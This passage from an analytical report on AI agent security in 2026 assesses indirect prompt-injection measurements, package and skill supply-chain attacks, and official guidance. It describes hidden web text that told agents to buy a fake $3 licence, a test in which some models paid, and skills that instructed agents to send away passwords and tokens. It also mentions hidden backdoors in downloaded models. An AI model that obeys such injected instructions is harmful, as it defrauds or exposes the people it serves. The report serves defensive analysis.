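The companies also interpret similar texts differently from Google. Unit 42 grades severity by what would happen if the injection worked, so it rates a hidden line telling an AI system to delete its database as critical. Google also calls such commands malicious but considers the simple example it found unlikely to succeed. Sewani's list of attacks includes a blog whose hidden footer asks AI systems to credit the author and repeat the word "cows". He thinks templates shared between sites suggest organised tooling, but site owners copying a joke from each other would leave the same pattern. Help Net Security's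 *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* concludes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Unit 42 also gives percentages from data its company's systems collect, but doesn't say how many cases they represent. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of the attackers' aims it recorded, whereas destructive commands made up about 1% of the injections in Khodayari's study. Visible text accounted for 37.8% of Unit 42's delivery methods but only about 1.5% of Khodayari's injections. The categories don't match exactly, but gaps this large suggest that the two teams were looking at different parts of the web. A vendor's data depends on which sites its customers visit and which threats its products look for. Unit 42's percentages therefore describe its own collection and shouldn't be applied to the web as a whole.

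### A $3 licence for a fake library

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) describes pages that seem less likely to be pranks. One posed as documentation for a Python library called requests-secure-v2 and used search-engine tricks to reach the top of the results. Hidden text told AI agents that they had to buy a $3 developer licence to fix an error. The page accepted cards and cryptocurrency, then displayed a fake licence key. The same operator had ten GitHub repositories that linked to similar sites.

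Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, then tested it with 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. Four of them paid: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted it as genuine in one test, but no model did when given the real site for comparison.

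Zscaler calls these results "measurable real-world impact", although they come from its own test. The operator's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media reports that none were for the amount the page requested, so there is no public evidence that any customer's agent paid. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), nevertheless attributes financial losses to the campaigns. An incident count based on that database would include this as a successful fraud.

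### Detections in companies' prompts

Companies that sell prompt filters can count the injections that reach a customer's AI system, which a search of web pages can't do. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reports that detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of observed prompts, while detections of short ones stayed roughly level. Check Point considers this consistent with a rise in indirect injection, because injected web pages and documents usually reach a model as part of a long text. Its promotional page, *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, states as fact that indirect prompt injections rose fivefold.

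The cautious version is reasonable, but attackers may not have become five times as active. According to the report, prompts grew longer as customers adopted agents that read web pages and documents. A longer prompt gives a detector more chances to flag something, including an article that merely quotes an injection. Check Point also sees only its own customers' traffic, so a few large customers connecting agents to the web that spring could have affected the figure. Filters can also flag text that would not have worked as an attack.

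### Malicious packages and how many agents install

Package registries are easier to measure because their contents are public. GMO Flatt Security, a Japanese security company, monitored six of them, including npm and PyPI, for 181 days from 19 February to 18 August 2026. According to TechTarget Japan's *npmやPyPIなどで悪性パッケージ約3万1000件 開発端末から秘密鍵を奪う手口* (2026), the company examined about 19 million samples and judged about 31,000 of them, roughly one in 600 or 170 a day, malicious enough that registries should stop distributing them.

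The total depends heavily on what counts as one package. The 19 million samples probably include several versions of many packages. The TanStack worm's first attack could add 42 to the count if each package is counted once, or 84 if each malicious version is counted. The total also doesn't measure how many people installed any of them.

Bloom Security estimates that agents install nearly 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, but not how many of them are harmful. If agents chose those packages at random from GMO Flatt's samples, each machine would get a malicious one about every two months. The real rate is presumably much lower, because agents mostly install well-known packages, while most malware on PyPI is in new ones. Bloom's figure is better evidence of how many installations a human reviewer would have to check, which is about 16 every working day.

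### Skills and connectors

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (August 2026) reports on Zenity Labs' investigation of skills.sh, a registry of agent skills run by the cloud company Vercel. Attackers published harmless copies of existing skills under similar names. Once the copies had many downloads, the attackers added instructions for the agent to collect passwords, keys and tokens and send them elsewhere.

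One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, but that isn't the number of people affected, and some installs must have come before the attackers added anything harmful. Zenity could not say how many people lost credentials, so the headline's claim about victims is poorly supported. The researchers also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills and hundreds of empty names that somebody seemed to be reserving. Those figures don't give a rate without the number of skills examined. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but anyone who had already installed one still has to delete it.

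Check Point Research found security weaknesses in 40% of the 10,000 connectors (Model Context Protocol servers) it reviewed. This is not a count of attacks, since careless developers presumably built most of the weak servers. The company also scanned about 46,500 published npm packages and found that 428 accidentally included a Claude Code settings file, which records commands the developer has approved. About one in 13 of these files contained a working credential, which is roughly 33 packages, or one in 1,400 of those scanned. Some of the credentials were npm tokens, which may let a thief publish malicious versions of packages.

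### The 340% rise

Many articles say that prompt injection attacks rose by 340% in a year. They disagree about who found this out.

| Where the figure appears | Who gets the credit | What rose |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly, at the software company Waxell | Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US nonprofit | Documented attempts |
| AI Magicx's *Prompt Injection Attacks* | OWASP, a software-security organisation | Attacks |
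| ThreatCluster's *OrcaRouter AI Threat Report 2026 Highlights Rising Prompt Injection Risks* | OrcaRouter, an AI company | Attacks |
| AstraBastion's *State of AI Security 2026* | AstraBastion's own analysis of more than 10,000 incidents | Attacks |

Four organisations are unlikely to have independently measured exactly the same increase. Kelly's account traces the figure furthest back. It dates the CIS report to 1 April 2026 and says CIS drew on "industry threat intelligence" from the last quarter of 2025. CIS was therefore repeating a figure that someone else had produced, probably one or more security companies, and none of the accounts traces it further.

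A 340% increase means 4.4 times as many attempts, but that can't be checked without knowing who counted them, on which systems, and how many there were in each year. The number may be correct for some company's customers, but it isn't a reliable measure of how fast attacks are growing in general. Sources also strengthened the claim as they repeated it, changing "documented attempts" to "attacks", and AI Magicx adds that this is the fastest-growing category of cyberattack in the world.

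Witts (2025), in *HackerOne*, reports that prompt-injection findings on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay researchers to report flaws, rose by 540% in a year. Valid AI reports of all kinds rose by 210%. If HackerOne counted both in the same way, prompt injection roughly doubled its share of AI reports, and the rest of the increase came from the growth in AI reports overall. The 540% rise is in flaws that paid researchers found, so it can reflect more companies offering rewards for AI flaws, even if criminals' behavior does not change.

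### Frequent crude attempts and rare severe breaches

If the retailer's agent read pages chosen at random from Common Crawl, about eight in a million would contain an injection that the keyword search could find. If the agent followed 0.6% of these, as the commercial models did in the trials, it would follow one for roughly every 20 million pages read, and the most likely result would be a reply full of random numbers.

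An attacker who has chosen a target takes steps to get malicious content in front of the AI system. The operator of the fake Python library pushed its page up the search results for a particular task, and anyone can email the retailer's support address directly. The attacker can also revise the text until it works. The success rate of copied jokes on web pages is therefore almost no guide to the success rate of a targeted attack, and a few serious attempts can still cause a serious breach.

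Harm from packages is just as uneven. The two malicious versions of LiteLLM published in March would add only two to a count like GMO Flatt's, but people and build servers downloaded them more than 119,000 times. Thousands of the other malicious packages may have had hardly any users.

So changes in these totals are a poor measure of the retailer's risk. If site owners put requests for random numbers on another 10,000 pages, Khodayari's count for Common Crawl would double, but the support agent would be about as safe as before. If a thief stole the release credential for the agent's mail parser, the count of malicious packages might rise by only one, but the thief could steal the retailer's database password the next time the retailer built the agent.

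## What official bodies recommend and what organisations have adopted

Most official advice on AI security is voluntary, including the main guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it together, and CISA (2026), the US agency for civilian cyber security, announced it on 1 May.

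ETSI, a European standards body, uses firmer language. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it, but the deadline did not apply to companies. The standard's entry in Estonia's catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation as its basis. A company is bound by a "shall" only if it claims to meet the standard or signs a contract that requires it to. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on earlier guidelines from CISA and the UK's NCSC. When ETSI and these agencies agree, they are partly repeating the same advice.

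The EU AI Act is binding, but Article 15, its rule on the security of high-risk systems, doesn't apply yet. It requires these systems to resist attempts to manipulate them, such as data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, and explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards before the rules took effect. The retailer's support agent probably isn't high-risk while it only answers tickets, but it might be if it also decided which customers could pay in instalments.

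NIST's work on agents was still at an early stage in the first half of this period. NIST plans overlays that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system, and has proposed separate ones for single agents and for groups of agents. It first released an annotated outline for predictive AI. In January 2026, the publication list for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) contained only its taxonomy of attacks. NIST's guidance is voluntary, but it can become a condition of selling to the government. Congress has told the Pentagon to create a security framework for the AI it buys, and in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, Crowell & Moring expects the Pentagon to consider NIST's AI guidance when it does.

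OWASP publishes lists of risks, which companies often use as checklists. Its 2025 list for language-model applications puts prompt injection first. OWASP developed a second list, for agents, with more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. In the launch announcement, Tal Skverer of the vendor Astrix Security says that agents in production are still in their early stages (OWASP, 2025). The ranking in this second list therefore probably reflects experts' judgement more than counts of attacks.

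### Acting on strangers' text without approval

The six agencies come closest to forbidding an agent to act on its own on untrusted content. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. Taken literally, this rules out the retailer's support agent, which routinely reads payment records.

But for riskier work, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that several agents approve an action with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve one with high stakes. They leave each organisation to decide which actions fall into which group, so the retailer would have to judge whether a $40 refund needs a person's approval. Approval by several agents may be a weak safeguard if they all read the same email, because an injection that works on one could work on the others.

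One of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios closely resembles the retailer's system. An agent sorts support tickets and looks up accounts, and the organisation adds an outside scheduling component without reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises that component. The agent relies on earlier permission checks, so it makes account changes that should each have required a new check. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Narrow database credentials would limit this attack too.

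ETSI does not limit the kinds of task an AI system may perform. It requires operators to give the system only the permissions its function needs, and to assess the risk of granting them. It recommends that developers and operators make human oversight possible, but no provision requires a person to approve a particular action. The retailer could meet these provisions and still let its agent send every reply unsupervised, provided it had documented the risk.

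Another ETSI provision requires systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Nobody can promise this for prompt injection, given how well adaptive attacks performed against published defences. ETSI accepts elsewhere that some risk will remain after a company applies controls, but it doesn't give an acceptable success rate or a number of attempts to test, so an assessor would have to decide how much resistance is enough. Meta's Rule of Two is easier to check, because the assessor only has to see whether an agent has all three properties the rule lists.

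The agencies also recommend filters for injected prompts, but acknowledge that input controls only partly reduce the risk. They recommend allow lists of approved tools too, which partly conflicts with the view of Ariel Fogel, the security researcher who warned about attacks that need only two of the three conditions for data theft. Poireault reports that Fogel also warned that allow lists have sometimes made attacks easier, because the commands the attacker needed were already approved. A list of approved websites would not have stopped the theft of credentials through GitHub comments either. Allow lists are still worth having, but they need limits on what each approved tool may do.

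For industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps and turbines, the agencies refer readers to separate CISA principles on governance. They advise limiting agents to low-risk tasks, which would exclude an agent that opens valves at a water plant. But they also observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so some operators have evidently gone further than the advice allows. Cyber defence is also hard to describe as low-risk, because an agent that defends a network usually needs wide access to it. Yet in July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI for security work, while warning about prompt injection and misuse of privileges.

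### Responsibility for someone else's model

Under the ETSI standard, a retailer that downloads a free model and fine-tunes it on old tickets is both a system operator, because it runs the model, and a developer, because it adapted the model. It therefore takes on duties that a company renting a finished system would mostly leave to the provider.

If the downloaded model has poor documentation or security, ETSI requires the retailer to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add controls to reduce it and share the explanation with users. The retailer must also rerun evaluations on any released model it plans to use. Rerunning them is a sensible way to find ordinary faults but may miss a backdoor. If the retailer buys from a provider instead, it must carry out due diligence and should check that the provider follows the standard.

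The agencies advise organisations to define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their own policies, but none of the guidance settles who pays if the model leaks customers' records. Although the retailer can name a responsible manager in its policy, that policy can't make an anonymous uploader on a model hub liable. For free models, the organisation that deployed the model is likely to bear most of the consequences.

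The agencies also point out that responsibility is hard to trace in a system of several agents. If one agent plans a payment, another retrieves the account details and a third sends the money, the logs may not show which agent made a mistake. The roles ETSI defines help with contracts between companies, but they don't solve this technical problem.

### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, published the results of an investigation that began in April (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). According to Smalley (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026), they made 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The report doesn't itself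 impose a ban.

The chairmen compare these models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a mast, because a company can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. The committee also warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how such models behave.

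The experiments on backdoors support that last warning by showing that a developer could hide harmful behaviour in a model, but they don't show that any Chinese developer has done so. An attacker could also upload a tampered copy of an American model to a public hub, and a rule based on the original developer's country would not block it.

Some of the report's other evidence concerns different dangers. The chairmen cite a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that an American developer found could build complete software exploits by itself, and a series of breaches at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model. Attackers can download these models whether or not federal contractors use them, so the proposed ban would do little to prevent such attacks. The report also draws on a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence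 Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distillation, or training their own models on the outputs of American ones, without permission. This harms the American developers but is weak evidence of whether the resulting models are safe to run.

Companies choose these models because they perform well and are cheap and easy to customise. Smalley gives the report's examples as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of the Cursor code editor), which use the models for tasks including customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairmen accept that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance, and they want to build one.

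Running a model on its own servers also gives the retailer more control. Customers' records don't have to leave those servers, and no provider can change or withdraw the version the retailer tested. However, the House report notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The retailer could therefore lose access to later versions, even if it keeps the copy it has.

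On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies will ignore security to save money at the start. Both claims could be true. A ban for federal contractors is easier to defend than a general one, because the data may be more sensitive and the government chooses its own suppliers. Such a ban would still depend on contractors knowing which models are in the products they buy.

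### Records of components

Official bodies agree more on keeping records than on when an agent needs approval. The House chairmen recommend an AI bill of materials and a standard for where models come from. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a trusted registry of outside components and an approved list of tools and versions. They also refer buyers to CISA's minimum elements for a software bill of materials. ETSI divides its provisions into requirements and recommendations.

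| Subject | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Keep an inventory, including how they depend on each other | – |
| Model files | Publish hashes so that others can verify them | – |
| Public training data | Document where it came from, how the developer obtained it and how the model uses it | Record each page's address and the time of download |
| Prompts and settings | Keep an audit trail of the prompts in the system | Log changes to system prompts and other settings that affect behaviour |
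| Use of the system | Log system and user actions | Analyse the logs for anomalies |

Existing bills of materials can name a dataset without listing its pages, and the recommendation on page addresses would help with this. If someone later reported that a site had carried poisoned text, the developer could check whether it had trained on that site during the relevant period. Because the recommendation is not mandatory, a developer could meet the standard with a much vaguer description. ETSI acknowledges that developers will probably discover poisoned data after training, if they discover it at all.

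ETSI doesn't define "model components", so it's unclear whether hashes for them would cover the templates and configuration files that developers often leave unsigned. Its inventory provision doesn't mention build tools, so the retailer might list every package in its agent but omit the vulnerability scanner on its build server. A tool of that kind led to LiteLLM's malicious releases in March.

The agencies advise keeping components up to date. If engineers take this to mean installing every new release immediately, it conflicts with PyPI's advice to delay all updates except urgent security fixes.

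### Reporting a breach

The guidance contains much more about preparing for an incident than about reporting one. ETSI requires developers and operators to publish a policy for receiving reports of flaws, and to create and test plans for handling incidents and recovering from them. Developers and operators should also help users contain the damage after an incident, on terms agreed in a contract. The standard sets no deadline for telling customers or a regulator. According to a summary in New Business, the NCSC also recommends response plans for when an agent fails, is misused or can no longer be controlled.

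Other laws may require a report. If the retailer's agent emailed a customer's records to a stranger, data-protection law could apply whether the cause was an injection or an employee's mistake. The AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems. But an injection that the retailer blocked, or a stolen release credential that nobody used, may not have to be reported under either law, which makes it harder to learn how often attacks are attempted.

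Even before anything has gone wrong, one ETSI provision requires developers to tell operators about security threats the developers cannot resolve, and operators to pass this on to users. Prompt injection seems to be such a threat, so the retailer would have to warn its support staff that a customer's email might influence the agent's drafts. This warning would be useful and take little effort.

A company also needs enough evidence to write an accurate report. The agencies warn that when an attacker acts through a trusted agent, the logs can look legitimate. If the retailer's log showed that the agent queried an account and sent an email, investigators would also need the text the agent had read to work out why. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs so that a hijacked agent cannot erase the evidence.

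### Evidence of adoption

Fogel, who works for the vendor Pillar Security, says most organisations are deploying agents faster than they can govern them. Poireault's account of his talk gives no sample, survey question or definition of "govern". The claim is plausible, but it is Fogel's impression and can't be turned into a percentage.

Surveys that ask companies about their controls would also have problems, because the answers depend on how respondents understand the questions. A manager at the retailer could truthfully say that the company inventories its AI components because a spreadsheet names the model, even if nobody has listed the packages around it. A company whose agent can't delete records but can read all of them could say that it restricts its agents' permissions. A company that once tried a few old injections could say that it tests for them. Respondents may also not know the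 answer. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of the use of Chinese models in the American economy is hard to track, so a company could unknowingly leave out a model inside software it bought.

Measurements of company practice avoid some of these problems but cover less. PyPI's estimate of unpinned LiteLLM installs and Wiz's scan for open LiteLLM gateways both concern one product, and one organisation can account for many installs or several gateways. The House investigators reviewed documents and internal evaluation records from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. Such a review can reveal more than a questionnaire, but three companies are too few to show what is typical.

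ETSI's standard has a companion document on assessing whether a system meets it. If independent assessors used it widely, the number of systems that passed would be better evidence of adoption than companies' own answers. That number would still only show whether companies had the required plans, records and tests, not how often their agents followed instructions in a stranger's email.
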